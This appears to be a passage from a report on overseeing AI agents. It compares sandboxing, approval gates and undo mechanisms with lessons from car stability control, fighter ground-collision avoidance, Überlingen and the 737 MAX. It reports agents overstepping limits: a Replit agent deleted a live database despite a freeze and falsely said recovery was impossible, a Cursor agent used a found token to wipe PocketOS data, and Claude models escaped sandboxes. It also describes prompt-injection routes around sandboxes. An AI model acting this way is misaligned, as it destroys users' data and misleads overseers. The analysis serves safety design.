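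Restoring everything can also do new damage. In their tests, returning a file to its earlier state erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a decision. If the mail-order firm restored yesterday's whole database, it would similarly lose today's orders, so it should restore only the deleted records.

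Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. They put 333 in the safest class, for read-only tools, and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts, and one of the two reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions. That review left 75 unchanged and moved 67 to a less reversible class.

Agents may seldom take irreversible actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible. If a person took two minutes to approve each action, the limit N ≤ 60 / (p × t) would be 30 actions an hour. It would rise to 3,750 if they had to approve only the irreversible ones. But an AI model classified the calls using limited information, and nearly half were for software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version.

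In some other kinds of work, the system doesn't reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied it to records of 1,209 ordinary runs from two sets of simulated tasks, including AgentDojo's. It would have asked for approval on 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 22%. A simple rule of asking about every change would have asked almost as often, 1,895 times. In the 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a specific harmful action, the system flagged that action every time, while the simple rule flagged it in 18. The system caught the other 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read private data.

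### Two databases deleted by agents

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a platform for building software by describing it, deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in the software enforced the freeze. The agent could reach the live data because the app used a single database for both development and real use, which Lemkin had not realised.

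The agent then said that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data manually, as Fortune (2025) reports. Two months earlier, Replit had launched a feature that could return both code and database to a checkpoint, typically up to seven days back. According to The Stack, Replit also wrote in its introductory documentation that a rollback would reverse database changes. Lemkin could have undone the deletion at once but nearly gave up, because he relied on the agent to tell him whether he could. Supervisors need to be able to find and use the undo function without relying on the agent.

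Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted they would make a freeze enforceable.

According to Replit's current documentation, its agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. But if the agent changes the structure of the development database, for instance by removing a column, that change reaches the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit first warns about changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a temporary copy of the live system, and waits for approval. The agent also writes the app's code, which runs on live data once published, so a faulty delete button could still destroy records.

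Lemkin had the right to delete his own database, so limiting the agent to actions he could also take would not have prevented the incident. Separate databases would have prevented it without taking that right away from him.

In April 2026 another agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, was working on an unrelated task and had found an access token on the user's computer.

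Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives an explanation from Railway, the company that hosted the database. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. A person who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through its API took effect immediately. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both.

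Railway says it later recovered all the customer's data. It now keeps deleted data for 48 hours however the request arrives, and delays deleting backups too. Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds, but 48 hours is enough for someone to notice that a business has stopped working. In this case, it would have helped to give the agent's deletions the same grace period as a person's.

### Whether agents are easier to restrain than employees

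In his Understanding AI essay on keeping agents under control, Timothy B. Lee argues that isolation works better on agents than on people. Employees do many different tasks in a week, and their employer can't predict everything they will need, so strict limits on access get in the way. A company can instead start a new copy of an agent for every task and give each copy a sandbox with only the information that task requires. Nobody has to watch the copy work. The supervisor checks the result and, if it is poor, deletes that copy and starts another.

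For important decisions, Lee expects organisations to keep writing and reviewing proposals before carrying them out. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and construction takes a year, a month of review adds little to the total time and may improve the design. Lee is responding to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, who warned in a 2024 paper that competition might force organisations to cut back on human checks. Lee replies that banks and hospitals could already work faster with less review, but choose not to because mistakes have such serious consequences.

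He is right that companies can isolate agents in ways that no employee would accept. Both deleted databases were within an agent's reach only because nobody had isolated the agent. His claim that most sandboxes need no real user data is less convincing outside programming. The mail-order agent could have tested its code on invented customer records, but these might not have included an empty "last order" field.

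His reply about competition holds best where physical work sets the pace, as with the factory. A review adds little delay to a year of construction, but software has no such construction period, so the delay matters more. Lee expected programmers to spend more of their time on reviews, but the company that doubled its output of code changes had people review a smaller share of them.

A reader of the essay objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out, and human approval only if the agent can't talk people into approving. Both points have some merit. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and in April 2026 it judged that its Mythos Preview model could do too much damage for a general release. But in the failures Anthropic describes in its own products, the weak parts were ones it had built itself, while widely used isolation software worked. Lee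 says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and his argument depends on that assumption. The argument is a good reason to isolate the agents that companies use now, but a much weaker reason not to worry about far more capable ones.

### Work that has to leave the sandbox

Many useful actions achieve nothing inside a sandbox. A payment has to reach the supplier, a customer has to read the message, and a contract has to bind both parties. IMDA contrasts scheduling meetings, which an agent can easily reschedule, with emailing people outside the organisation. It also warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, as a sale does.

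Sometimes a second action can make up for the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work through the screen, gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. The recipient may already have read the notification, though. Other effects, such as a completed financial settlement, can't be made up for this way, and the design marks them clearly so that the user doesn't think they have been undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that the ability to undo past decisions was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

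A company can delay an agent's actions outside the sandbox, for example by holding each payment until the next morning. Until then, the payment is as easy to cancel as a change in a sandbox. This works for paying suppliers but not for buying a train ticket that is about to sell out.

Fixed rules on an agent's actions can limit the size of a possible loss. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker recommends sending everything an agent does outside its sandbox through a single gateway that enforces such rules. Brooker works on agent safety at AWS, which sells such a gateway. One of his example rules allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. Whatever an attacker persuades the agent to do, the refunds can't exceed the total value of the orders. A shop with $400,000 of orders could still lose up to that amount, so it would probably want a daily limit as well.

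An agent may also get someone else to act outside the sandbox, as OpenAI warned in a 2023 paper on agents. Claude Code has a program outside its sandbox that decides whether each command must run inside. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive malicious instruction or a tired user's click could make this program run a command without the sandbox's protection. If an agent writes a script in the sandbox and its user runs it elsewhere, the sandbox no longer limits what the script does, so someone has to check any work that leaves the sandbox.

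### Sorting tasks by what could go wrong

IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a company in Singapore that automates office work, used these ideas to decide what its own IT support agent could do. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of support request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the request types into three tiers.

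| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
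| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of new software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

No engineer takes part in tier 1 requests, but a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. Dayos replaced its old support system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study is evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't establish that the scheme is safe.

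Some of the tier 1 ratings look optimistic. Dayos can cancel a wrongly granted access right, but it can't make the person forget what they read in the meantime. That mistake isn't fully reversible by Waghmare and Sufi's third requirement. A password reset for an impostor has the same problem, and asking the impostor to confirm the request doesn't help.

The tiers also allow quite different actions from a rule that limits an agent to what its supervisor can do. An employee who has forgotten a password usually can't reset it without the IT department, so limiting the agent to that employee's permissions would stop it from helping with one of the most common requests. An engineer has permission to release new software, so the same rule would let the engineer's agent release it too, but Dayos doesn't let the agent release software at all.

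## What aircraft and cars show about machines that do what operators cannot

Long before companies had AI agents, engineers had to decide whether machines may do things their operators can't. Cars and aircraft are a useful test of the rule because investigators have counted the crashes such machines prevented and studied some they caused. The driver or pilot here corresponds to the supervisor.

### Braking one wheel at a time

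A driver's brake pedal slows all four wheels together, but electronic stability control can brake each wheel separately. Its sensors measure the angle of the steering wheel, the speed of each wheel, the car's sideways acceleration and how fast the car is turning. A computer compares the course the driver is steering with the car's actual path. If the rear wheels slide to the right and the car begins to spin anticlockwise, the computer may briefly brake the right front wheel, which turns the car clockwise. It can also reduce engine power.

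No driver could do this by hand, so stability control violates the ability reading of the rule, A ⊆ C. *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) reports that it acts in a split second, often without the driver noticing, so it also violates the checking reading, A ⊆ V. The United States has nevertheless required it on all new cars and light trucks since the 2012 model year.

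Kahane, who worked for the US road safety agency NHTSA, studied 59 car models and 54 models of light truck (pickups, SUVs and vans) in the last few years before each model got stability control and the first few years after. To allow for the number of vehicles on the road, he compared the crashes it might prevent with crashes it could hardly affect, such as those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Cars without stability control had 353 fatal crashes that began with a rollover and 1,437 comparison crashes. Cars with it had 98 and 986. The relative risk was therefore

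(98 ÷ 986) ÷ (353 ÷ 1,437) ≈ 0.40

which is a 60% reduction. For all fatal single-vehicle crashes, leaving out those with pedestrians and cyclists, the reduction was 38% for cars and 56% for light trucks.

Other estimates are similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates in *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* that ESC cuts fatal single-vehicle crashes by about half. A study of ten years of fatal crashes, summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation, found a 33% reduction in fatal crashes of all kinds. *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025), which included non-fatal crashes, found that the risk of a single-vehicle rollover fell by 47.7%.

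Stability control had no significant effect on fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. In most of these collisions the driver had not lost control, so there was nothing for the system to correct. This lack of effect makes the other results more convincing, because if the cars with stability control just had more careful drivers, they would presumably have hit fewer pedestrians too.

People check stability control as a whole system rather than checking each use of it. Regulators set a performance standard it must meet before a car goes on sale, and statisticians later count the crashes. The driver still chooses where the car should go.

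### Pulling up when the pilot can't

A fighter pilot can pass out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target and forget the ground. Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, with the US Air Force and NASA.

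Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It needs no input from the pilot, who can override it.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same totals in December 2026, when announcing that Israel would install the system. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that it has also saved three F-22s. Popular Science describes two cases from 2020 in which the pilot lost consciousness. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground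 in one and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it.

These totals are weaker evidence than Kahane's because they have no comparison group, so somebody had to judge that each aircraft would otherwise have crashed. This is easy to judge when the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is diving, but harder when the pilot was only distracted. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but that is a claim about the system's capability, not a count of crashes prevented.

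A conscious pilot can also pull up, so Auto GCAS satisfies the ability reading. But the system is most needed when the pilot is unconscious and can't check or stop it. If it had waited for approval, those two pilots would have died.

The timing of the pull-up also keeps it from interfering with the pilot's own flying. Pilots sometimes fly very low on purpose, and a system that acted early would often overrule them. Under its design requirements, as Air Combat Command describes them, Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. By then the likely alternative is a crash, so even a clumsy pull-up is an improvement.

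### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were flying towards the same point over southern Germany, in airspace that Swiss controllers managed. Both had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots how to avoid them, but doesn't fly the aircraft. When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, their systems coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

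The Tupolev's TCAS told its crew to climb, and the 757's TCAS told its crew to descend. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that the controller ordered the Tupolev to descend at almost the same time. The 757's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators at BFU, lists 71 deaths, including everyone on board both aircraft.

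Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reports that investigators blamed both the controller, who was on duty alone, and the Tupolev's pilots. But international regulations were ambiguous, and national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* explains that the pilots' guide to TCAS called it a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. Under US rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS.

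A near miss in January 2001 had already shown this danger, when a trainee controller gave one of two Japanese airliners an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. According to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, the aircraft, carrying 677 people, missed by 35 feet because the pilots saw each other.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules so that an instruction from TCAS takes precedence over one from a controller. This goes against the usual idea that a person should make the final decision, but it makes sense here because TCAS chooses the two aircraft's manoeuvres as a pair. If a person overrules only one of them, the other can lead to a collision.

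### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner a system called MCAS that automatically lowered the nose when a sensor showed it pointing too high. Pilots could lower the nose themselves with thumb switches that moved the same part of the tail. They could also turn MCAS off, or counter it by raising the nose with those switches. In principle, MCAS therefore satisfied both the ability reading and the checking reading.

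False sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would react immediately and correctly. Aerospace America reports that the company tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off, such as a violently shaking control column. The crews on the real flights faced several alarms at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions, and that official guidance had let the company make such assumptions without clear direction on how to test them.

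The Lion Air pilots did not use the procedure for this kind of failure, although another crew had used it on the same aircraft's previous flight, according to AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience*. The Ethiopian pilots did turn the system off, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand, and they turned it back on. The earlier crew showed that pilots could stop MCAS, but a safety case needs an estimate of how often crews would manage it under pressure.

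Boeing then put new limits on MCAS. The aircraft has two of these sensors, and an official of the US aviation regulator told Congress that the system could no longer operate if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more (Shepardson, 2019). It could also act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The first limit makes a mistake less likely and the second makes it smaller, and neither depends on pilots reacting faster.

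Limiting machines to actions their operators can also take (A ⊆ C) would have allowed the original MCAS and forbidden stability control. An operator's ability to do the same thing by hand is evidently a poor guide to whether a machine is safe.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The 737 MAX pilots were in a position that the psychologist Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where computers were taking over control of chemical and other processes. Designers often automated everything they could because they considered human operators unreliable. They then left the operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that this was harder than the original job.

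Part of the difficulty is that operators lose skills they don't use. An operator who controls a process every day learns to adjust it smoothly, but after months of only watching may overcorrect like a beginner. Operators also gradually forget how the plant behaves. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

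Operators also need time to understand what is happening. In plants under manual control, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over must decide with much less information.

Watching an automatic system is itself hard. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

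Small aircraft still have this problem. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a US safety committee's warning that an autopilot can keep an aircraft on course while ice builds up on it or its fuel becomes unbalanced. The committee said that reliance on autopilots and declining skill at flying by hand contribute to crashes into the ground, which it estimates happen about 40 times a year. It did not say how many of these crashes automation caused, and it credited better cockpit technology with reducing such crashes overall.

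Bainbridge came close to stating the rule for AI agents. She wrote that if people have to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate they can follow, even if that is less efficient. But she presented this as an awkward consequence of relying on human monitors, not as the best way to design a plant. Companies install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so a person told to check every decision has, in her words, "an impossible task".

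For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She thought engineers should not build the plant if they couldn't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable. Where shutting down was simple and cheap, she suggested automating it.

### Which part of the work to automate

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a more precise way to describe how people and machines share a job. *What to Automate* (2014) summarises their distinction between the type of automation, meaning which part of a person's thinking or acting it supports, and its level, meaning how much control it has. The four types are collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying out that action.

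An agent that helps an accounts clerk could collect the invoices, work out which are due, choose which to pay and make the payments. Each part can have its own level of automation. When choosing payments, the agent might give the clerk a list of options, pay the ones it selects unless the clerk objects, or decide alone. A firm could let it collect and analyse invoices without supervision but leave the choice of payments to the clerk. The original rule compares only what the clerk and the agent are able to do, so it doesn't provide for such a division.

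People who work with automation may also stop checking things for themselves, a tendency called automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, such as when a clerk never looks at a forged invoice because the agent failed to flag it. It also leads to errors of commission, such as when the clerk agrees to pay the invoice because the agent recommended it, although the bank account is visibly wrong. Automation bias may partly explain why most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, although habit and haste could have had the same effect.

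### What happens when automation fails

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to find out whether more automation makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the machine had more control over some stage of the work, or if it also took on a later stage, such as choosing actions as well as analysing information. The researchers ranked the degrees within each experiment and calculated how well the ranking matched people's results. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1 and is positive if the result rises with more automation and negative if it falls.

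| Result measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what was happening | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

So more automation generally improved normal work and made people worse at taking over. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

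The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments where some machines only analysed information and others also chose the action. The degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. People who no longer choose actions may lose the understanding they need to take over. The researchers therefore recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a poor takeover would be a serious concern.

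Judging from the published correlations, that last figure, −0.90, appears to be the average of only two experiments, both by members of the same research team, because the other four did not measure performance after a failure. Most of the 18 experiments also used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform with complex systems at work, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't. Research on partly automated cars is mixed too. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers' workload at a poor level and others found it about the same as in manual driving.

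The meta-analysis is still a reasonable argument for making people approve or choose an agent's actions, but only where they may have to take over quickly. If the agent failed, the mail-order firm's employee would need to stop it and restore the records, not finish 40,000 deletions by hand. A firm can make both stopping the agent and restoring the records easy.

### What carries over to AI agents

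*AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to offices where agents do the work and a person monitors them. Much of it fits well. A monitor who sees hundreds of harmless actions for every dangerous one has the same difficulty staying alert as someone watching a quiet control panel. Employees who leave a job to an agent will also forget how to do it, and may then be unable to tell whether it was done properly.

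The ability reading wouldn't prevent this loss of skill. If an agent is limited to work its supervisor can do, the supervisor will at least have once known how to do it, but the limit doesn't keep anyone in practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, a firm could have its employees handle some cases themselves and let the agent do the rest at full speed. The people who need the most practice may be those whose agents seldom fail, because they get so little in their ordinary work.

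Firms should also avoid any safeguard that needs a person to react within seconds. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. For such failures, a firm needs a program that acts faster than its employees can, just as pilots have Auto GCAS. The mail-order firm's alarm for deletions of new customers could do this if it stopped the agent at once, and a false alarm would cause only a short delay. Stopping is easier in an office than in an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air while somebody works out what is wrong.

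Überlingen shows the danger of stopping only part of a plan. Suppose one agent copies customer records to a new database while another deletes the old ones. If the supervisor stops only the first agent, the firm may lose records that nobody has copied, so the stop button should halt both. A firm also has to decide in advance whose decision stands when an automated reviewer and the supervisor disagree about a payment. TCAS takes precedence over controllers because regulators judged it more reliable for one specific task. Few automated reviewers of agents have proved reliable enough for that, but a firm could reasonably let either the reviewer or the supervisor stop a payment, since refusing one seldom does much damage.

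### Where the comparison breaks down

Stability control can only brake the four wheels and reduce engine power, and Auto GCAS has only one manoeuvre, so engineers can test them in most of the conditions they will meet. An agent that can run commands has a practically unlimited range of actions, including some nobody has considered, such as the PocketOS agent's use of a token it had found. Even narrow functions can fail in untested conditions, as MCAS did, so a firm should expect more surprises from an agent.

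The older machines also have a simple aim that they can measure. Stability control reads the driver's intended course from the steering wheel, and Auto GCAS only has to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. The mail-order agent had to work out which customers its instruction covered, and got it wrong. An attacker who hides instructions in an email can also keep changing them until one version works, whereas an icy road does not adapt to stability control.

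Evidence about agents also goes out of date sooner. Kahane could use crashes from many years because a car's stability control changes little after the car is sold. By the same formula as for random tests, a firm that wants to be 95% confident that its agent destroys data in fewer than one task in 10,000 would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without such a failure. At 1,000 tasks a day, this takes a month. If the firm then switches to a new model, the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one. The same may be true if the firm gives the agent different tools or different work.

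A firm can make parts of an agent's work more like stability control by moving them into narrow tools. The mail-order firm could give its agent one tool that removes inactive customers, instead of general permission to delete records. Programmers would define "inactive" in the tool, decide how it treats empty fields, limit the number of deletions and make it keep a copy of each record. They could test it thoroughly before anyone used it, and the tests would remain valid when the firm changed the model. The tool could then delete thousands of records a minute, far faster than any employee. But it can do only the job its programmers planned for, and firms often want agents to handle unforeseen work.
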